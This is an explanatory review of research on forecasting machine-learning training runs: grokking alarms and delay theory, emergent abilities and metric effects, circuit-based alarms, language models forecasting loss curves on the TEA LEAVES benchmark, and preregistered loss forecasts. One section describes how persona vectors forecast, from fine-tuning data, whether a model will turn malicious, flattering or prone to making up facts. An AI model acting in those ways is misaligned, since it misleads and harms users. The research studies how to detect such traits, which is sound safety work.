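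The reported lead time of 1,020 updates comes from a different rule, which is triggered by a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements. This rule gave a warning in all ten runs, but in only five of ten on a new task, combining permutations of five objects. The average entropy at grokking was also higher on that task, at 0.655. In a simpler network without attention, entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 updates.

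Truong and colleagues also forecast the number of updates left before grokking as 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65, where H is the entropy. At an entropy of 0.70, the forecast is about 4,700 updates, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 updates away. They report an average error of about 4%, but this is for forecasts made one step before grokking, when predicting immediate grokking would be more accurate.

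### Fixed alarms on fresh runs

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) fixed their alarm rule before testing it and counted false alarms. They recorded the log probability that a network gave to the correct answer on 100 training examples and summarized these values by 19 quantiles. Over short stretches of training, they used dynamic mode decomposition, which other researchers use to extrapolate weights, to fit a linear model that predicts the next quantiles from recent ones. A large fitting error means the network's behaviour has stopped changing in a simple way. The alarm goes off when this error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive stretches.

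The test used new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The middle row is the rule they had chosen:

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The chosen rule had a median lead of 1,068 updates, but only four of its ten alarms (40%) were correct, and 29% of all runs grokked. On another group of seeds, the same rule gave almost no alarms and detected no grokking. Wang and colleagues present it as a way to find moments worth inspecting rather than as a general predictor of grokking.

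*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scored several alarms on 466 grokking runs that used either modular arithmetic or images of handwritten digits. A rule based on the overall size of the weights worked on ordinary runs, but its median lead time dropped to zero when Howe held that size fixed during training. Thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other. In one group of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that had settled on a wrong solution showed more apparent progress than networks about to generalize.

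Another sign failed a test that Howe had registered in advance, though it had first looked very promising, with a lead of 34,200 updates. It gave false alarms on new runs, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to training rather than the coming generalization.

### Predicting the delay itself

Forecasters would not need a warning signal if theory could predict the length of the delay before grokking. The free-energy test of grokking times explained little of the variation between runs, but two later accounts make more specific predictions.

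Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They measured how long small transformers of different sizes took to generalize on division modulo a prime number. They also trained the same transformers on random answers containing the same amount of information, which a network can only memorize. If memorizing is faster, the network should memorize first and generalize later. For division modulo 97, their fitted formulas give approximately:

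| Weights | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 290 |
| 147,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 200,000 | 62 | 130 |

Grokking should therefore begin at about 147,000 weights. The capacity to memorize the training answers is not enough for grokking. By Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per weight, about 39,000 weights could store them all, but networks well above that size still generalized without a delay.

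Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the measured crossing point ranked the primes almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. This offset changed with the training settings, so each new setting needs its own calibration. The formulas also predicted that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. None did at 193, 197 or 199, but five exceptions occurred at 173, 181 and 191.

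Song and Ye predict where grokking begins rather than how long it takes. Measuring a network's time to generalize requires training it until it generalizes, which leaves nothing to forecast for that network. The forecast comes from applying the fitted formulas to untested sizes and primes.

The solvable model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) does give the delay. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one useful feature equal to the label times a small strength ε, and d features of pure noise. With n training examples and d slightly below n, the network can quickly fit most of the labels using the noise, which is useless on new examples. Meanwhile the contribution of the useful feature, θ, grows slowly from a small initial value θ₀ toward 1, along the same kind of S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. Without weight decay, the time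 to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

T = ℓ ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))], with ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

where δ is the value of θ needed for that accuracy, and time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 noise features, with ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.001. Then ℓ is 500, an accuracy of 95% requires θ to reach 0.83, and the wait is about 4,250. Changing one setting at a time, and using the version of the formula that includes weight decay, gives:

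| Change | Time until 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4,250 |
| θ₀ ten times smaller | 5,400 |
| ε half as large | 8,500 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 5,170 |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | Never |

Simulated training runs agreed with the theory, including its prediction that too much weight decay prevents the network from reaching the target. The delay occurs in this model even without weight decay, which many accounts of grokking treat as central. To use the theory to predict when a real run will grok, a forecaster would have to know which features are useful and how strong they are. The model also starts with its useful feature, whereas a transformer learning arithmetic has to discover one.

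### Task accuracy from the first fifth of a run

Most abilities of language models improve less abruptly than in grokking, and a forecaster can try to extend each task's accuracy curve. The usual method is a logistic scaling law, which uses an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on one task from average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces it with NeuNeu, a small transformer that learns from finished runs how accuracy curves continue.

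NeuNeu predicts a run's later accuracies from its accuracies so far and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Two models with the same average loss can give very different probabilities to individual tokens. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, each tested on 66 tasks. They then gave it the first 20% of new runs and had it predict the rest.

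NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic laws, even though the logistic laws received the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on model families and tasks left out of its training, including one family with models of up to 12 billion weights. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

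About 90% of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the token probabilities. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using the run's own accuracy, which the logistic laws do not use. The comparison did not include a persistence forecast, which also uses that accuracy, so NeuNeu's skill score is unknown.

A low average error is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict sudden changes. It could miss a jump of 40 points on one task and still have an average error of 1.99 points, if the errors on the other 65 tasks averaged 1.4. Even without such jumps, accuracy was harder to forecast on some tasks than on others. The error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. All the tasks required the model to choose between options, so the results may not apply to writing code or long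 answers.

### Jumps made by the metric

Some sudden changes in ability come from the way researchers score a test, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The jump from 3% to 35% looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability, although accuracy per digit rose by the same amount both times. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics that give no credit for a near miss.

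The same effect contributes to grokking in Gning and Dohmatob's model. In the example without weight decay, θ takes until time 3,450 to reach 0.5, when test accuracy is only 63%. It reaches 0.9 about 1,100 time units later, when accuracy is 99.9%. Gning and Dohmatob cite work by Levi and colleagues on linear networks, where accuracy changed sharply because of the scoring rule, without the network discovering a new representation.

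Forecasters can use this argument by predicting the accuracy per digit and converting it to accuracy on whole sums. They still need to forecast the jump, because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong for anyone who uses the answer. The conversion is harder for multiple-choice questions, where a model can give the correct option a higher probability than before and still choose another option whose probability has risen more.

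Some jumps remain even on a smooth metric. Howe measured, in nats per token, how much better the public Pythia models predict a random sequence when it repeats. This advantage was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training and about 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint examined, after roughly 2.1 billion. The measure has no pass threshold that could have created the jump, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how gradual the change was.

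### Abilities that are still at chance

While models perform a task at chance level, their performance curve is flat and gives a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning weaker models on the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a lower level of general ability than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that level further. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed. In some cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the ones they had used. The method forecasts across a family of models, so it cannot be used to predict when a particular run will gain the ability.

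Howe studied the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence, in small language models. The circuit depends on a simpler part, a previous-token head, which makes each position attend to the one before. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy between updates 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold about 975 updates earlier, and the order in which it did so across seeds matched the order of copying almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the seeds equally well, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 updates before copying.

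Howe then froze the rule, which predicts that copying will appear 825 to 1,125 updates after the alarm. It was correct for all ten seeds of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten seeds on a different artificial language. The alarm never went off in the six runs where Howe had removed the repetition, which left the model nothing to copy. These tests are much stronger evidence than a correlation in finished runs.

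Howe also tried to break the rule by using a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. The rule gave false alarms in all ten runs where the induction circuit could not form. Requiring an early trace of copying as well as the previous-token head removed these false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 updates.

The gap of 975 updates between the alarm and the appearance of copying depended on the optimizer's settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way through the updates before copying appeared. A new rule, that copying appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm, was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate. It is less precise than the old rule. For an alarm at update 5,500, the predicted range is about 1,400 updates wide instead of 300.

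Public models show the same order of events. After 1 billion tokens, a model in the OLMo-2 family already had the previous-token head but could not copy. Copying appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens, but the gap between the two checkpoints is too wide to measure the lead time. The approach also requires knowing in advance which circuit an ability depends on, and researchers do not know this for most abilities of large models.

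Forecasting whether an ability will appear at all can be harder than forecasting when, since some small models never learn tasks that others learn under identical settings. Howe's alarms may help with this, but the experiments do not show it, because the only runs that never learned to copy were ones where copying was impossible.

### Forecasting traits from the training data

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character, for example by making it more likely to flatter users. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such changes from the fine-tuning data alone, before training began.

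Malice, flattery and making up facts each have a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations. It is computed by prompting the model to answer questions with and without the trait, averaging the activations for each kind of answer, and subtracting the second average from the first. A fine-tuning dataset's projection difference is how far its answers lie along this vector on average, minus the same measurement for the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers average 3.0 and the model's own average 1.2, the projection difference is 1.8, and fine-tuning should push the model toward the trait.

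The comparison with the model's own answers matters because some prompts bring out a trait in any answer. A dataset full of requests for praise may score high for flattery, but training on it will not change the model much if the model already answers the same way.

The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on datasets that either displayed one of the traits or contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. The further a model's activations moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning, the more strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. This movement can only be measured after fine-tuning, but the projection difference can be calculated beforehand and also predicted the trait scores well.

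These correlations come from datasets built to contain different amounts of bad material, which are easier to rank than ordinary datasets. A correlation alone is also not enough to predict how strongly a model will show a trait. For that, a developer would have to calibrate the projection difference on earlier fine-tuning runs of the same model.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried the method on real conversations between people and chatbots. Fine-tuning on the conversations with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on a random selection. This was still true after another language model removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait, so the method can find harmful examples that a reader of the data would miss.

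## Blind forecasts of logged training runs

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on runs they had trained themselves, or on runs that shared a recipe. Zhao and colleagues instead compared forecasters on 682 public runs that other people had trained for their own purposes. Their benchmark, TEA LEAVES, covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each forecaster must predict the rest of a run from its first 20%.

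### How the test works

The benchmark has 150 runs of each kind, mostly from well-documented projects, and another 232 that 184 authors had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The forecaster gets the early part of the loss or reward curve, the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. It then gives a median forecast and an 80% range at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 language models this way, along with methods that use only numbers.

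The three main test sets were fixed before any model was tried on them. Related runs were kept apart because runs in the same sweep, which differ only in a few settings, often have nearly identical curves. One simple method, which continues a loss curve by averaging the most similar past curves, had a skill of 0.85 when it could use other runs from the same sweep and 0.57 when it could not.

The main test includes only runs that finished, which makes it easier than forecasting a live run that might fail.

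### One forecast in detail

One test run trained a tiny language model with a single layer for 1,058 updates. Its loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of the run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave these forecasts for the second half:

| Share of run | Forecast | 80% range | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.70 | 5.28–6.12 | 5.70 |
| 60% | 5.54 | 5.10–5.98 | 5.50 |
| 70% | 5.40 | 4.95–5.85 | 5.42 |
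| 80% | 5.26 | 4.80–5.75 | 5.28 |
| 90% | 5.12 | 4.65–5.62 | 5.22 |
| 100% | 4.98 | 4.48–5.50 | 5.14 |

The average error over all eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for the persistence forecast, for a skill of 0.96. Given only the curve, the same model had an average error of 0.58 and a skill of 0.53. Its explanation mentioned that such a small network can't reach a low loss and that the logged loss might include extra penalty terms. It also assumed that the learning rate would decay near the end, which may be why its last two forecasts were too low.

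### Loss curves and rewards

The table shows the skill of the two strongest language models overall, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and of LC-PFN, the best of the main curve-fitting methods:

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

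GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62 on pretraining and fine-tuning combined. This gap could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08. The language models' lead on reinforcement learning is much clearer. Noise in a reward curve can be as large as its early trend, which leaves little usable signal for a method given only the curve.

Not every language model did well on rewards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, worse than persistence, because it predicted that rewards would keep rising. In about half of its forecasts, the predicted curve went outside the range of values the run reached.

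The settings, description and code helped most when the early curve was misleading. On pretraining runs where learning-rate warmup took up at least half of the prefix, this context reduced Claude Opus 5's error by 36%. But on 100 other questions, two OpenAI models did about as well with the context of a different run from the same source as with the correct context. The models may have used the context mainly to identify the type of run.

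Context also made some forecasts worse. For fine-tuning runs that went through their data several times, Claude Opus 5 typically predicted 2.7 times the real fall in loss when the prompt gave the number of passes, and it usually mentioned memorization or overfitting in its explanations. In one run with ten passes, the loss fell from 0.625 at the cutoff to 0.526 at the end. The model predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the context. Across all loss curves, its skill was 0.71 without context and 0.65 with it.

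### How much of the run to show

On 100 of the loss curves, Zhao and colleagues varied how much of the run the forecasters saw. Here, every skill is relative to the same baseline, which is the persistence forecast made at 20% of the run:

| Share of run seen | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LC-PFN | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.18 | −0.77 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0 |
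| 50% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The language models forecast much better than LC-PFN early in training, but LC-PFN had caught up by the halfway point. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reported that a model's final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training. These findings are compatible because the forecasts improve steadily and the earliest useful point depends on how much error a developer can accept.

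When given no curve, GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate than the persistence forecast made at 20%. On another 100 questions, it could still rank the runs within each source, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.82 between predicted and actual final losses.

### Sparse and noisy logs

Every method lost much of its skill on the community runs. Zhao and colleagues first checked whether poor documentation was the cause. Deleting details such as the base model and the dataset, or adding everything they could recover from the models' web pages, changed the error by at most 4%.

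For each run, they then found the smooth curve that fitted best in hindsight and divided its error by that of persistence. The ratio was 0.09 on the main test sets and 0.225 on the community runs, so the community curves were harder to fit even in hindsight. Two percent of a run typically contained 59 logged values in the main sets but only 7 in the community runs. Thinning the main curves to the same density raised their ratio to 0.132, and then adding noise typical of the community runs raised it further to 0.214. Together, these changes reproduced 95% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and the noise accounted for more than half of that.

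This is good evidence that sparse, noisy logs make a run harder to forecast, but it is based on the best fit in hindsight, not on the language models' errors. The type of training also matters. On the 92 community runs that used reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other language models did no better than persistence. On the rest, their errors were 36% to 45% lower than persistence's.

### Past runs help more than extra effort

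A forecaster can also learn from related runs. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each question, they also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep. These curves reduced the model's error on loss curves by 39%, while curves from three random runs reduced it by only about 3%. With a database of 17 runs, the reduction was 10%, which could be chance. However, retrieval more than doubled the error on 11% to 16% of the questions.

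Using past runs doesn't require a language model. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can also take in settings and other curves, had a skill of 0.82 with the same three runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.80. GPT-5.6 Sol was better on pretraining and FT-PFN on fine-tuning.

Giving the language models more tools helped much less. Zhao and colleagues let them work as agents for up to twenty turns, running Python and, in one version, searching papers and code. The agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning rose by 0.09 with Python alone and by 0.11 with both Python and search, but it showed no clear gain elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. In an earlier pilot, agents usually fitted a formula to the curve, but in 250 attempts they never revised a forecast after writing it down.

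### Small trained forecasters

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights on 918 logged runs, which took a little over an hour on one GPU. The model learned to predict each later value as a multiple of the last observed one. Its skill was 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, close to the scores of the much larger models. It scored −0.33 on rewards, and training on more public runs did not bring any of these small forecasters above zero on rewards in the test set. A later version, trained for longer on a larger, rebuilt collection of runs, scored 0.22 on rewards in a separate set of runs.

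Public runs raise the question of whether a language model has seen the outcome before. To check, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs that began after they had fixed the forecasters and prompts, from owners who appeared nowhere in the test sets:

| Forecaster | All 129 runs | 110 pretraining runs | 19 reinforcement learning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraTrees | 0.76 | 0.83 | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
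| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Small trained model | 0.72 | 0.79 | −0.27 |
| LC-PFN | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.41 |

The language models kept their skill on runs they could not have memorized. ExtraTrees, which averages the forecasts of 500 randomized decision trees trained on past runs, did best overall, although its lead over the language models could be due to chance. It suits a lab with many smooth loss curves but is poor at forecasting rewards.

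Leakage is a separate concern for the small trained model. Some of the larger training collections included 22 runs linked to test runs, but removing them and retraining changed the skill on loss curves by at most 0.022. Under a much broader definition that counts shared family names as links, about half of the 918 original training runs were linked to some test run. The result on the later runs is therefore safer to rely on.

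Seed noise doesn't explain most of the remaining error. On the pretraining runs from Marin, the largest source, Claude Opus 5's average error was 0.15 nats, or 25 times the seed noise of 0.006 nats in Zhao and colleagues' own small models. Seed noise may be larger in other models, but forecasts can probably still improve.

### Detecting failures in advance

To test whether a failure can be predicted from a run's log, Zhao and colleagues matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy ones from the same source. In the failed runs, the loss jumped and never recovered, the reward collapsed, the computation produced invalid numbers, or reinforcement learning moved the model too far from its original behaviour.

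In the first experiment, each method saw a stretch covering 10% of the run, which ended shortly before the failure. The table shows how often each method rated a random failing run as riskier than a random healthy one:

| Method | 2% of the run before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
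| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The boosted trees used simple statistics of the curve and did about as well as the language models. LC-PFN was no better than guessing, presumably because it learned from curves that flatten smoothly.

In the second experiment, the methods checked each run up to four times, with alarm thresholds set to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Boosted trees caught 41% of the failures, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and Claude Opus 5 29%. An alarm for sudden loss spikes caught 17%. A rule based on how far a model had moved from its original behaviour caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues had used the same measure to label 38 of the 100 failures.

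The boosted trees caught 41% of failures, but stopping a run at every alarm would waste more compute than it saved. On average, it would save 20% of the compute for each failing run and waste 17% for each healthy run. Across the 300 runs in the test, it would save the compute of 20 full runs and waste that of 34. Automatic stopping would save compute overall only if more than about 46% of all runs were going to fail. Using the alarm as a reason to look more closely would waste much less compute.

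Other measurements may give better warnings. These methods saw numbers from the log, not the weights or the model's outputs.

### Changes that the early curve can't show

Developers often plan a change for later in a training run. To test whether language models can predict the effect of such a change, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 models, each with 124 million weights, for 500 updates. In half of them, they froze the embeddings, the weights that represent each token, from update 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 updates.

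In 36 pairs, the runs differed only in this change. Choosing the run with the lower loss at update 100 was right 46% of the time. Given a description of the change, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116.

Assuming that every unusual change is harmful would also have given the right answer for all 36 pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 models, some with a helpful change that froze the embeddings from update 50 until update 150. On 36 new pairs, half with a harmful change and half with a helpful one, GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time and Claude Opus 5 was right 35 times. In 18 further pairs, the run that was behind at update 100 always finished ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each got all 18 right with the descriptions and all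 18 wrong without them.

These results show that the models can use a description to predict the direction of a change, which curve fitting cannot do. But both sweeps involved the same mechanism, and its effects were large, averaging at least 0.097 nats. None of the eight changes tried first improved on the normal recipe by enough, so the helpful change only removed a handicap. Ranking small improvements to a good recipe would be more useful to developers, but it is probably much harder.

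The models were less accurate when the two runs in a pair differed in how long the learning rate decayed at the end. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 73% of 33 pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%, the same accuracy as always choosing the run currently in the lead.

### Choosing which runs to continue

Suppose a developer trains ten runs to 20% completion and continues only the one with the best forecast. This uses 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/10, or 28%, of the compute needed to train all ten to the end.

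Zhao and colleagues replayed past sweeps under this rule. In ten pretraining sweeps from two projects, continuing the one run that GPT-5.6 Sol preferred gave a final loss close to the best in the sweep. On average, the gap was at most 1% of the difference between the sweep's best and worst runs. Keeping the current leaders needed a quarter or half of the runs to do as well:

| Source | Cost using GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost keeping current leaders | Saving |
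|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, 6 sweeps | 29% | 44% | 33.5% |
| DCLM, 4 sweeps | 36% | 63% | 42.6% |

These savings come from ten sweeps, which is too few to rely on. In a broader comparison that kept a quarter of the runs, no forecaster was significantly better than keeping the current leaders. Across all the language models and sweeps, the forecasts led to a better choice than keeping the leaders in 26 cases, a worse one in 141 and an equally good one in 366. They saved nothing on the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, where the current leaders often finished best.

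A higher skill score doesn't guarantee better choices. On the Marin sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.75, but the run that Claude Opus 5 picked as best had a final result 19% of the sweep's range away from that of the actual best run. An error shared by all the forecasts in a sweep lowers the skill score without changing the order of the runs, while small independent errors can leave the score high but put the runs in the wrong order when their results are close.

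Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they forecast the progress of AI agents doing research tasks. Forecasts for a single agent did not beat the persistence baseline, but forecasts based on all the attempts at a task ranked the tasks well by how much progress remained.

### Forecasts registered before a run

Some developers publish a forecast before training starts. Marin did this for its Delphi series, and the forecast came within 0.2% of a large run's final loss. Marin designed the series to extrapolate from small models to large ones, using a recipe that sets the configuration for each compute budget, according to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The largest model had 25 billion weights, and its training used 10²³ arithmetic operations. If its final loss was around 2.3 nats, an error of 0.2% would be about 0.005 nats, less than the standard deviation between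 seeds in Zhao and colleagues' small sweep.

Marin made a second forecast for a model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion weights for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had registered a predicted final loss of 2.252 before launch. The run finished with a lower loss, so the forecast was too high.

These forecasts are harder than those in TEA LEAVES because they use no data from the run they predict, but easier because the same team designs the small runs and the large one to follow a common recipe. Two runs from one lab are not enough to show how often such forecasts fail. Marin also uses the Delphi models to forecast scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

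The accuracy of a forecast for a large run also depends on how the developers respond to problems. After Marin changed the architecture of its unstable 32-billion-weight model, the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, according to the Google Open Source Blog. The team later had to repeat the final stage of training because of contaminated data and a problem with how it shuffled examples. A forecast from the early loss curve could have been right about the final loss only because the team fixed problems that the curve had not revealed.

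Developers need to know how far off a forecast could be before they spend money on a large run. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when a scaling law extrapolates to more compute than it was fitted on. The usual calculation assumes that the formula is correct and the errors are normally distributed, and either assumption may fail at a new scale. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's 80% ranges in the replayed sweeps contained 80% of the final values, but the model had already been given a fifth of each run.
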